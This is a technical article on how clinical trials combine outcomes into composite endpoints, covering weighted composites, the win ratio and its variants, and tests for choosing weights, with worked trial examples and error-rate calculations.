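TRANSFER-AMI enrolled 1,059 patients who had received clot-dissolving drugs for a major heart attack. It compared early PCI with standard care, in which most patients had their arteries examined later. *Routine invasive management after fibrinolysis in patients with ST-elevation myocardial infarction* gives the original result. Within 30 days, 11.0% of the early group and 17.2% of the standard group (p = 0.004) had died or had a reinfarction, heart failure, shock or severe recurrent ischaemia (a renewed shortage of blood to the heart).

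Bakal, Westerhout and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of early percutaneous coronary intervention vs. standard therapy after fibrinolysis*, reanalysed the trial using a weighted composite endpoint. In the standard analysis, event-free survival was 0.89 with early PCI and 0.83 with standard care. With clinicians' weights, including 0.1 for recurrent ischaemia, it was 0.93 in both groups (p = 0.54). Weighting also shrank the difference when they pooled three similar trials, and p rose from 0.01 to 0.44.

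The effect sizes explain the change. Early PCI reduced recurrent ischaemia from 2.1% to 0.2% and reinfarction from 5.7% to 3.4%. At weights of 0.1 and 0.2, these reductions are equal to about 0.65 deaths per hundred patients. Westerhout and Bakal report that the differences in death and shock were in the opposite direction. At weights of 1.0 and 0.5, a few extra cases would cancel that benefit.

The reanalysis shows that the original result depended on counting recurrent ischaemia and reinfarction as equal to death. Early PCI did reduce the chance of having at least one of the five events, which is what the original analysis tested, so the reanalysis does not show that that analysis was wrong. It also does not show that the two treatments are equally good, because the confidence intervals for the weighted scores, 0.91 to 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.95, still allow a difference of a few hundredths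 in either direction.

The reanalysis was also post hoc, and it added weights and started counting repeated events at the same time. Other weights might have given a different answer. The American patients valued a heart attack at 1.12 and an admission for angina at 0.28. If we apply those figures to reinfarction and recurrent ischaemia, the same reductions are worth about 3.1 deaths per hundred, nearly five times as much. The survey didn't cover shock, so we can't redo the whole analysis with its weights.

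Weighting can also create a significant result. Udogwu and colleagues invented a trial in which treatment A led to 61 deep infections, 30 healing problems and 98 superficial infections, and treatment B led to 91, 55 and 42, respectively. The totals were almost equal (189 and 188), and the first-event hazard ratio was 1.02. With their weights, the totals became about 103 and 141, and the hazard ratio fell to 0.72, with a confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.90. A third analysis, which used the weights to rank the patients, found no significant difference.

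### Weighting hazards and event rates

Another approach multiplies each component's hazard by its weight before adding the hazards up, which gives the weighted all-cause hazard:

λʷ(t) = Σ wⱼλⱼ(t)

Here λⱼ(t) is the hazard of event j at time t and wⱼ is its weight. The weighted hazard ratio is the treatment group's weighted hazard divided by the control group's. With this calculation, giving diabetes a weight of 0.05 moved DREAM's hazard ratio from about 0.41 to 0.65. The estimand is clear, but the ratio can change over time even if the treatment's effect on each component is constant, because the mix of events changes.

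In their 2019 paper, Ozga and Rauch advise teams to set the weights at the planning stage, in three steps:

1. Give the most important event, usually death, a weight of 1.
2. For every other event, ask how many would be as harmful as one death. If the answer is five, the weight is 0.2. If five are as harmful as three deaths, it is 0.6.
3. Try several sets of weights on the event rates expected in the trial, and plot the survival curves that result.

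They also recommend that no weight should exceed 1. In their example, two events have hazards of 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.5. Weights of 1.3 and 0.8 change these to 0.26 and 0.24, but the total is still 0.5, so the weighting seems to have had no effect. Weights of 1 and 0.6 give a total of 0.38. Both sets would give nearly the same hazard ratio, because it depends only on the proportion between the weights. The rule mainly makes the weighted curve easier to read, because the curve then shows the chance of being neither dead nor in a condition considered equally bad.

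Weighting can raise or lower a trial's power. Giving a frequent event a low weight usually reduces power if the treatment mainly affects that event. Ozga and Rauch's test was more powerful than an earlier one in simulations, but they caution that it may not always keep the type I error rate at its intended level.

Weighted event-rate models count all of a patient's events, whereas the original weighted hazard ratio uses only the first. In the version that Duoerkongjiang and colleagues describe, each event adds its weight to the patient's running total, and the result is the ratio of the rates at which the two groups' totals grow. The model allows for some patients being more prone to events than others, but assumes that the ratio stays constant over time.

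The table shows how much four patients would contribute under each method, using the weights of 1.0 for death, 0.3 for heart failure and 0.2 for reinfarction.

| Patient's events | Unweighted first event | Weighted hazard, first event | Weighted composite endpoint (score lost) | Weighted event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinfarction, then heart failure | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Four episodes of heart failure | 1 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
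| Heart failure, then death | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Death only | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The weighted first-event hazard does not count the death in the third row, a serious fault in a method meant to give death its proper importance. Ozga and Rauch (2022) extend the method to later events by averaging the weighted hazard ratios for first events, second events and so on. In the event-rate model, four episodes of heart failure count for more than a death, and a patient who dies early adds nothing more to the group's total, so a drug that keeps very ill patients alive may increase that total. A team therefore has to choose the method as carefully as the weights, and fix both in advance.

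### Are the numbers arbitrary?

All these methods are open to the objection that nobody can show that a stroke is worth 0.53 of a death rather than 0.6, so the result depends on an arbitrary number. Ozga and Rauch reply that equal weights are at least as arbitrary. Barnhart argues that every method uses weights, whether or not they are stated. The first-event analysis gives every event a weight of 1, and the win ratio, which ranks outcomes, gives every win the same value. She regards stated weights as an advantage because readers can see them.

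The reply is convincing as a point about values. Of the 160 Dutch patients, 129 rejected weighting all events equally, and neither patients nor trialists in the American survey gave revascularisation more than half the weight of death. Any weight for it between 0.2 and 0.5 would be closer to both groups' views than a weight of 1. The surveys are much less useful for weighting heart attack and stroke, because equal weights are closer to the American patients' views than the trialists' weights are.

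One practical advantage of equal weights is that nobody can adjust them to get a better result. Prespecifying unequal weights gives much the same protection, but it does not ensure that the weights are right.

Teams can also avoid committing to exact weights. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers developed a test that covers a family of weights. A team might specify only that death counts at least as much as stroke, and stroke at least as much as heart attack. The method then gives confidence intervals for all the sets of weights that fit this order, while limiting the overall risk of a type I error. These intervals are wider than the interval for a single set. Even this loose order would exclude the preferences of the many patients who consider a disabling stroke worse than death.

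A simpler precaution is to publish several results. *Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026) describes severity weights as "value judgments" and recommends reporting the unweighted result, the weighted result and the results across a plausible range of weights. If they all agree, the conclusion depends little on the exact weights.

### Use in practice

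Reed and Gouda wrote in July 2025 that "very few" trials had planned a weighted composite as the primary outcome, and that researchers mostly used them in secondary and exploratory analyses. Researchers also had no established way to calculate how many patients such a trial would need, because the number depends on the rate of each event, the treatment's effect on each and the correlations between them. Software is another obstacle, since only the event-rate model had a ready-made package among the weighted methods that Duoerkongjiang and colleagues reviewed in September 2026.

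The largest recent application is also a secondary analysis. *Patient-Centered Evaluation of Anticoagulation in Atrial Fibrillation* (Shoji, Gouda and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 58,634 participants from four trials that compared newer anti-clotting drugs with warfarin. The weights came from a best-worst survey of 1,028 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Barnhart, who also worked on the analysis, lists them as 1 for death, 0.83 for a disabling stroke, 0.53 for major bleeding, 0.28 for a moderate stroke, 0.13 for a clot elsewhere in the body, 0.10 for less serious bleeding and 0.04 for a minor stroke.

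Over two years, patients on the newer drugs had the equivalent of 11.74 deaths per hundred, compared with 12.85 on warfarin, a difference of 1.11 (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.61). Among 5,913 frail patients, those on the newer drugs had the equivalent of 0.50 more deaths per hundred, but the interval ran from 1.39 fewer to 2.40 more, so the analysis does not show which treatment is better for them.

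As in DREAM, the frequency of each event still mattered. Multiplying Barnhart's event counts by the weights gives a rough estimate of each event's contribution. Less serious bleeding made up 42% of all events but about 10% of the weighted total, while deaths made up 26% of events and 59% of the weighted total. Strokes of all kinds, which these drugs are meant to prevent, made up only about 4% of the weighted total.

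## Ranking outcomes instead of weighting them: the win ratio and its relatives

A trial team may agree that death is worse than a stroke without agreeing on how many strokes are as bad as one death. Ranking methods require the team only to order the outcomes by severity, not to give them numerical weights. They compare patients in pairs, first on the worst outcome and then, if they tie, on the next worst. An endpoint that works this way is called a hierarchical composite endpoint.

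Li (2026), in *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, links the method to three earlier papers. Finkelstein and Schoenfeld's 1999 test gives a p-value but no effect size. Buyse's 2010 "generalised pairwise comparisons" can handle outcomes of any type. In 2012 Pocock's team introduced the win ratio, which gave trial reports a single number for effect size. *Win Ratio in Biomedical Science* reviewed 82 articles that used the win ratio. Of these, 68 were on randomised trials, and 59 of those 68 used it for a primary outcome. The method was first used in heart trials, but Haque's *From Composite Outcomes to Win Ratio*, a conference talk from May 2026, also lists uses in critical care, cancer and surgery.

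### Nine pairs

Suppose a trial follows three treated patients and three control patients for 12 months. The team ranks death as more serious than hospital admission and counts a later event as better than an earlier one. Comparing every treated patient with every control patient gives nine pairs.

| | Control: died at month 4 | Control: alive, admitted at month 3 | Control: alive, no event |
|---|---|---|---|
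| **Treated: died at month 10** | Win (later death) | Loss (death) | Loss (death) |
| **Treated: alive, admitted at month 6** | Win (death) | Win (later admission) | Loss (admission) |
| **Treated: alive, no event** | Win (death) | Win (admission) | Tie |

Death decides five of the pairs. In the other four both patients survived, so the comparison moves on to admissions, which decide three and leave one tie. The treatment has 5 wins and 3 losses, which three common measures summarise differently:

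- win ratio = wins ÷ losses = 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67
- win odds = (wins + half the ties) ÷ (losses + half the ties) = 5.5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.57
- net benefit = (wins − losses) ÷ all pairs = 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22

A win ratio or win odds of 1, or a net benefit of 0, means neither group did better. Each patient appears in three of the nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the standard error has to be calculated from the patients rather than the pairs.

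A first-event analysis would reverse only one of these results. The treated patient who died at month 10 would instead beat the control patient who was hospitalized at month 3 and lived.

The win ratio ignores ties, so it can make a small effect look large. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* reanalysed IAMI, a trial of flu vaccination after a heart attack, in which 88% of pairs tied. The win ratio was 1.40, but the win odds were only 1.04. Those figures imply about seven wins and five losses in every hundred pairs, a net benefit of 2%. In large samples the tests for the three measures are equivalent, so the choice of measure affects the apparent size of a benefit far more than its statistical significance. Only nine of the 82 articles in the review used win odds, and four used net benefit.

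Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) ranks patients by their overall outcomes instead of ranking individual events. Diao (2026), in *Recent Advancements in Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR) Methodology*, gives an example for heart disease with five categories, from best to worst: alive with no events, alive with one non-disabling event, alive with more than one, alive with a disabling event, and dead. The result is the probability that a treated patient ends up in a better category than a control patient, plus half the probability of a tie, so 50% means no difference. The same calculation on the nine pairs gives 5.5 ÷ 9, or 61%. DOOR can account for combinations of events, as the second and third categories do. A variant gives patients partial credit according to their category, which reintroduces explicit weights.

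### The weights in a ranking

A ranking still contains weights, and they work in opposite ways within pairs of patients and across them. Within a pair, the higher-ranked outcome counts infinitely more than the lower one. Reed and Gouda point out that no number of lesser events can make up for one higher-ranked event, so a patient who has a single heart attack loses to one who needs repeated procedures to reopen an artery. *Interpretational Challenges of the Win Ratio in Analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which every treated patient has a severe non-fatal event and then dies slightly later than the control patients. The treatment wins because only the deaths count.

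Barnhart observed that every win counts the same across pairs. A win on a symptom questionnaire in one pair cancels a loss on death in another. An outcome's influence on the result therefore depends on how many pairs it decides, which the team does not choose.

McCoy, Leopold and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Standardized Net Benefit*, express this as a weighted sum:

net benefit = Σ rₖΔₖ

Here rₖ is the share of all pairs that reach level k because they tied on every level above it, and Δₖ is the proportion of those pairs that the treatment wins minus the proportion it loses. In the example, all nine pairs reach the first level, where the treatment has three wins and two losses, and four reach the second, where it has two wins and one loss. The sum is 1 × 1/9 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 2/9, the same net benefit as before. The shares rₖ act as weights that come from the data.

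Anything that creates or breaks ties changes these weights. If the example trial had stopped after eight months, the treated patient who died at month 10 would still have been alive. Assuming that patient had no earlier admission, the result would have been six wins, one loss and two ties, a win ratio of 6. With the full 12 months of follow-up, treating admissions within three months of each other as equal would turn one win into a tie and lower the win ratio to 1.33.

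In TASTE, another of the registry trials, the share of tied pairs also fell with longer follow-up, from 89.7% at 30 days to 77.7% at one year. In their talk *Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025), Thomsen and De Backer say that death will dominate the result in long trials but not in short ones.

McCoy's team, who work for the heart-device maker Edwards Lifesciences, showed in simulations that the net benefit can rise without the treatment being any better. When they kept the treatment's effect at each of three levels nearly constant and changed only the share of pairs that reached the last level, from 8% to 85%, the net benefit rose from 0.067 to 0.167. In another simulation, the treatment affected only the last level, a symptom score. The net benefit rose from 0.02 to 0.10 when they ignored differences of up to five in the number of second-level events instead of counting every difference.

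Comparing patients is also harder when some leave the trial early, which statisticians call censoring. Fang and Li (2026), in *Making Censored Pairs Count*, separate genuine ties, where both patients are known to have survived to the end, from ties that occur only because someone left. Without a fixed end date, each pair is compared over a different period, so the win ratio partly depends on when people dropped out. Li, Lei and Dong (2026), in *Probabilistic Win Ratio Method for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints with Coarsened Outcomes*, warn that treating unresolved comparisons as ties can distort the influence of each component.

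Both papers count such pairs fractionally. Suppose a control patient is admitted to hospital at month 3 and leaves the trial at month 6, while a treated patient has no events in 12 months. The comparison on admissions is clear, but nobody knows whether the control patient survived the year. If the estimated probability that both patients survived the year is 0.9, Fang and Li's method counts the pair as 0.9 of a win on admissions, before a correction for dropout. The method keeps the original ranking and fixed time horizon but relies on a model of who would have survived.

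### A trial broken down by level

The TRILUMINATE trial compared catheter-based repair of a leaking heart valve with medical therapy. The trial ranked death or valve surgery first, then the number of admissions for heart failure, then an improvement of at least 15 points on the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, which asks patients about their symptoms and daily life. Pairing each of the 175 patients in one group with each of the 175 in the other gives 30,625 pairs. The first three columns show the counts from Troendle (2026), *Extensions of Win Time Methods for Clinical Trials*. The last column shows wins minus losses, divided by the total number of pairs.

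| Outcome | Repair wins | Ties | Control wins | Contribution to net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 25,097 | 2,644 | +0.008 |
| Heart-failure admissions | 1,948 | 20,278 | 2,871 | −0.030 |
| Questionnaire | 6,516 | 11,634 | 2,128 | +0.143 |
| **Overall** | **11,348** | **11,634** | **7,643** | **+0.121** |

The win ratio was 1.48, the win odds 1.28 and the p-value about 0.02. All of the benefit came from the questionnaire. The groups were nearly level on death and surgery, and the control group won more pairs on admissions. Without the questionnaire, the win ratio would have been 0.88.

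Feeling better is a real benefit that patients may value highly. But a reader who knows only that the trial ranked death first and had a win ratio of 1.48 could easily conclude that the repair saves lives or keeps people out of hospital. Symptom ratings are also easier to bias than deaths, particularly when patients know whether they had the procedure.

Other trials also rely on their lowest level, as TRILUMINATE did. EMPULSE compared the drug empagliflozin with placebo in acute heart failure, and Reed and Gouda report that about two-thirds of its wins came from the same questionnaire. The average difference in score was 4.45 points, just under the 5 to 10 points that researchers usually consider noticeable.

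Survival can instead account for most of the net benefit. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* covers TENSION, a trial of removing clots from the brain after a major stroke. Only 2% of pairs tied, the win ratio was 1.61, and survival accounted for 15.7 of the 22.8 percentage points of net benefit. Many of these patients die within a year, so death decides many pairs.

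A trial of finerenone for heart failure falls between the two. *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics* reports a win ratio of 1.17 at 24 months. Cardiovascular death contributed 0.6 of the 2.6 points of net benefit, admissions 1.3 and urgent visits 0.7. Urgent visits decided only 2.1% of pairs but supplied more than a quarter of the net benefit. The three trials have win ratios between 1.17 and 1.61, but the ratios alone don't show how different the benefits are.

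### Objections to the win ratio as a measure of effect

Thomsen and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies, accept that the win ratio can test whether a treatment has any effect, but they object to using it to measure the size of the effect. Most of their examples also apply to win odds and net benefit.

The first problem is that the win ratio depends on how much patients vary. Suppose a treatment raises every patient's test score by one point. The win ratio is 3.17 if the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, but 1.76 if the standard deviation is 2. Measurement error also lowers the ratio because it adds to the spread. In a simulated two-year kidney trial, noise in the blood tests lowered the win ratio by 9% or 13%, depending on how the analysts estimated each patient's rate of decline. A trial with more uniform patients or more precise tests can therefore produce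 a larger win ratio for the same drug.

The ratio can also change when analysts combine groups of patients. In one example, a drug raises average scores from 50 to 55 in half the population and from 60 to 65 in the other half. The win ratio is 3.17 in each half but 2.18 in the whole population, because many pairs now match a patient from the low-scoring half with one from the high-scoring half. Win ratios are therefore hard to compare across trials with different mixes of patients. Odds ratios and hazard ratios have the same weakness, so pooling trials requires care with any of these measures.

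Another example, Hand's paradox, concerns what the ratio means for an individual. Suppose we could see how three patients would score both with and without a treatment, where higher scores are better.

| Patient | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

Two of the three patients do better with treatment, so comparing each patient with themselves gives a ratio of 2. Comparing every treated score with every untreated score gives three wins and six losses, a ratio of 0.5. Patients usually want to know the first ratio, but a trial can estimate only the second, since nobody receives both treatments at once. The example is a weaker objection to the win ratio than it looks, because a verdict of harm is quite reasonable here. The treatment lowers the average score from 4 to 3, since one patient loses five points while the others gain one each.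 Thomsen and colleagues concede that the case is extreme. Still, it shows that a win ratio of 2 does not mean a patient is twice as likely to gain from the treatment as to lose.

Finally, pairwise results can form a cycle. If treatment A produces scores of 2, 4 and 9, B produces 1, 6 and 8, and C produces 3, 5 and 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win ratio of 1.25. A single two-group trial cannot produce a cycle, but one can arise when reviewers rank several treatments from separate trials or when evaluators compare many AI models in pairs.

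Thomsen and colleagues recommend using a fixed follow-up period, reporting results for each component, and not combining outcomes that differ greatly in severity. The first two recommendations are easy to adopt, but the third would rule out many trials that use the method, since trialists choose a ranking mainly because their outcomes differ in severity.

### The case for keeping rankings

The argument became heated in 2025. Packer and Butler subtitled an article on heart-failure trials "Academic desperation or investigator decadence?", while Davison, Cotter and Koch titled theirs "Hierarchical composite outcomes are here to stay, despite the limitations of the win ratio". The second title distinguishes ranking outcomes from summarizing the results with a win ratio. Critics can easily conflate the two, but someone can reject that summary and still want to rank outcomes.

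Thomsen and De Backer made the same distinction in a joint talk in September 2025. After setting out the objections, they discussed what would be lost by abandoning rankings altogether. One of their examples was a cancer trial that counted how many patients developed severe mouth sores from radiotherapy. A patient with moderately severe sores for two days counted the same as one with worse sores for weeks. A drug that delayed the sores and made them milder and shorter-lived might fail on that endpoint, and each improvement might be too small to detect separately.

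The talk proposes using hierarchical composites where the expected signal is weak and the gain from combining outcomes outweighs the added complexity. Combining them may be worthwhile because some patients die before the team can measure the main outcome, or because the team wants to assess benefits and harms together. The components should share a biological mechanism, be measurable with similar objectivity and respond in the same direction, and no less important component should dominate the result. TRILUMINATE is a poor example of the method by that last standard.

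Other summaries can keep the ranking but express the result as time. For the mouth sores, De Backer suggests grading each patient's condition daily, fitting a model to those grades and reporting the average number of days with severe sores. Troendle's "win time" similarly estimates how much longer treated patients spend in a better state than control patients. In HF-ACTION, a trial of exercise for heart failure, the estimate was about 34 days over the average follow-up (p = 0.053), while the ordinary first-event analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 (p = 0.072). A number of days is easier to explain to a patient than a ratio of wins to losses. Troendle also says that win time in effect gives death more weight than the win ratio does, which makes a significant result less likely when the treatment has no overall benefit.

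### New versions from 2026

Li's continuous-weighted win ratio relaxes the rule that a higher outcome overrides a lower one completely. With two outcomes, each pair's score is

S = (1 − w)q₁ + wq₂

where q₁ and q₂ are 1 for a win and −1 for a loss on each outcome, and w depends on how close the two patients are on the more important one. One option is w = exp(−d²/2τ²), where d is the difference between them and τ is a number that the team chooses. Two patients who are exactly level on the first outcome have w = 1, so the second decides. If they differ by τ, the second outcome has 61% of the influence, and if they differ by 2τ it has 14%. This avoids the abrupt switch at a tie margin, where a tiny change in one patient's result can hand the whole decision to a different outcome. Li's simulations show more power when the treatment mainly affects the lower outcome, and possibly less when it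 mainly affects the higher one. A team that chose τ after seeing the results could exploit this, so Li says to fix it before unblinding.

To set the weights across pairs, McCoy's team propose a priority-standardised net benefit, which replaces the shares rₖ with weights written into the plan. Their illustrative weights for three levels are 50%, 30% and 20%, or 60%, 30% and 10%. Applied to TRILUMINATE's counts, these would give net benefits of about 0.036 and 0.015 instead of 0.121. If the first two levels are weighted 5 to 3, the net benefit stays positive as long as the questionnaire has more than about 4% of the weight.

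Fixed weights can make a trial more vulnerable to bias. When McCoy's team added a false improvement of 10 points to the treated group's symptom scores, a fixed weight of 20% on symptoms produced a significant result in 88% of simulated trials. The ordinary win ratio did so in 20% or 45%, depending on how many pairs reached the symptom comparison. A weight of 2% reduced the figure to between 5% and 6%, but would also hide most real improvements in symptoms. McCoy's team also accepts that the shares outcomes get in the ordinary win ratio are sometimes right, because how often an event happens is part of how much harm it does. Fixed weights also require a team to choose numbers, which many people use a ranking to avoid.

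Even the order of outcomes can be hard to settle. Reed and Gouda note that clinicians have chosen it in most trials, and that the ranking of outcomes below death is largely subjective. Putting death first can also be disputed, since more than half of the Dutch patients in Vaanholt's survey cared more about avoiding a disabling stroke than about avoiding death. In three of the 82 articles in the review, mortality came third.

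Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, suggest that a team in doubt should list every order and tie margin it considers reasonable, and claim success only if the treatment wins under all of them. If death always comes first, admissions and quality of life can go in either order, and the quality-of-life margin can be 5, 10 or 15 points, there are six analyses, and the team reports the smallest of the six net benefits. Averaging them would be more forgiving, because results of 0.08 and −0.02 have a positive average even though the control group does better under one of the two orders.

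Requiring all six analyses to succeed, as with co-primary endpoints, does not raise the risk of a type I error but does reduce power. In simulations with 300 patients per group, the method detected a strong benefit in 92% of trials but a weak one in 19%. In another scenario, where the two orders gave opposite results, an analysis that used only the favourable order found a significant benefit in 37% of trials, although the true net benefit in the least favourable analysis was −0.12.

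### How regulators see these methods

The FDA has been fairly receptive to ranking methods. Thomsen and colleagues cite its approvals of tafamidis and acoramidis for cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, in which ranking methods provided the primary analysis. For tafamidis, only the Finkelstein–Schoenfeld p-value appears, without a win ratio. The FDA's *LEADER 3D*, an undated case study of mavorixafor, a drug for a rare immune disorder, calls the win ratio appropriate when outcomes differ in importance and there is clear consensus about their order. The agency decides case by case whether to accept the components, the ranking and the analysis, and it wants to discuss the statistical plan during trial design.

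According to the same document, one benefit of the method is that it avoids diluting the effect with less important or more variable components. That holds only when the higher-ranked outcomes decide most of the pairs. In TRILUMINATE, the least important component outweighed the others.

European regulators seem more doubtful. Aguirre Dávila (2025), in *Hierarchical composite endpoints*, used an AI search to go through letters that regulators wrote to companies seeking scientific advice on planned trials. Of 2,524 letters that contained the word "composite", 29 mentioned the win ratio and 11 a "hierarchical composite". In the 2,268 letters with a composite in the definition of the primary endpoint, five definitions included the word "hierarchical" and none mentioned the win ratio. These counts don't show how many proposals regulators turned down, and they may be low simply because few companies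 asked.

Aguirre Dávila, who works at Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut but was giving a personal view, also described what regulators advised. They rarely accepted hierarchical composites as primary endpoints, allowed them as secondary endpoints with caveats, and found them useful in some sensitivity analyses. They worried about how to interpret the results, about lower-ranked outcomes mattering less than those above them, and about the composite hiding harm in a component. In one letter, regulators did not object to a win ratio but expected it to play "only a minor role" beside the analyses of single components.

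Regulators themselves suggested the win ratio more than once in one situation, where the proposed endpoints combined death with a serious event that can recur and the other available methods risked bias if the treatment affected survival. They gave this advice before European regulators issued an opinion on how to analyse recurrent events, and Aguirre Dávila does not regard it as a general endorsement.

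European guidance on composites also says that a treatment should at least not worsen the more important components. TRILUMINATE tested a device, but a drug company with the same results would have to explain why the control group did better on admissions.

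## Letting the trial's own data choose the weights

A trial team that cannot settle on weights might calculate them from the trial's own data. The idea is most appealing in rare diseases, where patients are few and nobody knows beforehand which symptoms a drug will relieve. If the drug helps patients walk but does nothing for their breathing, equal weights dilute a clear effect with noise. Better weights would make the trial more sensitive, but weights calculated from the data could also reflect differences that are only due to chance.

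People use data to set weights in four ways, and the risks differ a great deal:

1. The team estimates the weights from earlier data, such as a completed trial in similar patients, and writes the numbers into its plan.
2. A formula calculates the weights from the new trial's data, with all patients pooled and the treatment groups hidden.
3. A formula compares the treatment groups and picks the weights that separate them best, under a rule that the plan states in full and that corrects for the search.
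4. Somebody who has seen the results picks the weights.

Weights from earlier data are prespecified, so they need no correction, but they can still be poor. According to *Optimal composite scores for longitudinal clinical trials*, they provide the hoped-for gain in power only if they suit the new trial's tests, patients and design.

Weights from pooled data are also safe. If the treatment has no effect, the group labels are arbitrary and can be shuffled among the patients. Shuffling them doesn't change the pooled data or the weights calculated from them, so the weights cannot favour whichever group happened to do better.

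When a formula picks the weights by comparing the groups, the weights favour whichever group did better by chance. The team can correct for this because the plan specifies exactly which options the formula searched. No valid correction exists for weights that somebody picks after seeing the results, because nobody else knows how many weights, components or follow-up periods that person tried or would have tried.

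### How much a search inflates the error rate

Suppose a trial has K components. For each one, let zᵢ be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, with positive values favouring the treatment. If the treatment does nothing, each zᵢ follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials. Assume for now that the components are uncorrelated. The weighted composite is

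Z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √Σ wᵢ²

With weights fixed in advance, Z is also standard normal, and the cut-off of 1.96 still gives a 2.5% risk of falsely finding a benefit. Now let an analyst see the zᵢ first and choose any weights that are not negative. The best choice gives each positive zᵢ a weight proportional to its size and every negative one a weight of zero. As long as at least one is positive, the result is

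Z_max = √Σ max(zᵢ, 0)²

For example, values of 1.8 and 0.9 with equal weights give Z = 2.7/√2 = 1.91, just short of significance. Weights of 2 and 1 give 4.5/√5 = 2.01, and the trial succeeds.

To find how often this produces a false success with two components, take the possible signs in turn:

- Both values are negative in a quarter of trials, and no choice of weights can then show a benefit.
- One value is positive in half of trials. The analyst puts all the weight on it, and it exceeds 1.96 in 5% of these cases.
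- Both are positive in the remaining quarter. Z_max² is then z₁² + z₂², which follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and it exceeds 1.96² in 14.65% of these cases.

The overall risk is ½ × 5% + ¼ × 14.65%, or about 6.2%. The same reasoning works for any K. The number of positive values follows the same distribution as the number of heads in K coin tosses, and when there are j of them, Z_max² is chi-squared with j degrees of freedom. For a cut-off c,

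P(Z_max > c) = Σⱼ (K choose j) 2⁻ᴷ P(χ²ⱼ > c²), for j from 1 to K

Statisticians call this mixture a chi-bar-squared distribution. The table gives the error rate at the usual cut-off and the cut-off that would bring it back to 2.5%.

| Components | False findings of benefit at 1.96 | Cut-off that restores 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.35 |
| 3 | 10.9% | 2.62 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 3.02 |
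| 8 | 42.6% | 3.46 |

Correlation between the components changes the proportions in the mixture. With two components, both get a positive weight in a share arccos(ρ)/2π of trials, where ρ is their correlation. This share is a quarter when they are uncorrelated. The error rate is 4.9% at a correlation of 0.5 and 7.4% at −0.5. It is lower for positively correlated components because they tend to agree, so the analyst gains less by choosing between them. Allowing negative weights raises the error rate much more, to about 15% for two uncorrelated components and 57% for five.

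The table's cut-off of 3.02 covers every non-negative weighting of five components, including weights chosen post hoc, provided those five were the only candidates. If the analyst searched eight components and reported only the ones that received any weight, a reader who applied the cut-off for five would accept false findings in 7.3% of trials.

### O'Brien's tests

The tests that O'Brien proposed in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984) avoid searching for the outcomes that did best. They start from a t-statistic for each outcome, which is the difference between the groups divided by its estimated standard error, and add these up. The ordinary least squares (OLS) version gives them equal weights:

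t_OLS = Σtₖ / √(sum of all the entries of R)

R is the table of estimated correlations between the outcomes, with 1s along its diagonal. The denominator grows as the correlations increase, because overlapping outcomes provide less separate evidence.

*Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Tamhane and Dmitrienko, 2010) applies the test to an osteoarthritis trial with 178 patients. The t-statistics were 1.67 for pain and 2.18 for physical function, and the correlation was 0.36. The combined statistic is therefore 3.85/√2.72 = 2.33, with a one-sided p-value of 0.011. Neither endpoint would have been significant if tested separately, because the p-values were 0.049 and 0.015 and the simplest correction for two tests requires 0.0125.

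In the same trial, a search for weights would have gained little. The best non-negative weights would have raised the statistic only from 2.33 to 2.38, while the correct cut-off at this correlation would have risen from 1.96 to about 2.29. The corrected p-value would have been about 0.020, nearly twice the p-value for equal weights.

O'Brien also proposed a version that ranks all the patients on each outcome, adds up each patient's ranks and compares the totals between the groups. A trial of idursulfase for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, used this method for its primary endpoint, which combined walking distance with lung capacity. The combined p-value for weekly treatment against placebo was 0.0049, compared with 0.01 for walking distance alone and 0.07 for lung capacity alone.

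### Why generalised least squares can give negative weights

O'Brien's generalised least squares (GLS) test gives outcomes unequal weights, which are the row sums of the inverse of the outcomes' correlation matrix, R. An outcome that is highly correlated with the others gets a low weight because it adds little information, and the weight can even be negative.

Suppose walking has a correlation of 0.8 with both balance and rising from a chair, which have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. The GLS weights are then in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1, with walking negative. GLS assumes the treatment has the same effect on every outcome, measured in standard deviations. If so, subtracting walking removes some of the benefit from the total but cancels a larger share of the random error, which the outcomes have in common, and the expected test statistic is about 14% higher than with OLS.

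If the assumption is false, GLS can indicate a significant benefit even when treated patients did worse on every outcome. For example, t-statistics of −2.6 for walking and −0.5 for each of the other outcomes give a GLS statistic of +2.07. Tamhane and Dmitrienko warn of this possibility and recommend OLS for clinical trials, partly because GLS is not generally more powerful. They note that likelihood-ratio tests, another way of combining outcomes, can also indicate a benefit when every observed difference is harmful.

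Negative weights do occur with real data. In *Efficiency of Multivariate Tests in Trials in Progressive Supranuclear Palsy*, Yousefi, Höglinger and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a trial of tilavonemab for progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease. GLS gave a negative weight to gait, one of the ten items on the rating scale they used. When they dropped that item, other items got negative weights in some simulated trials. They warn that the test's error rate can exceed the intended level if the treatment makes some items worse and has no effect on the rest.

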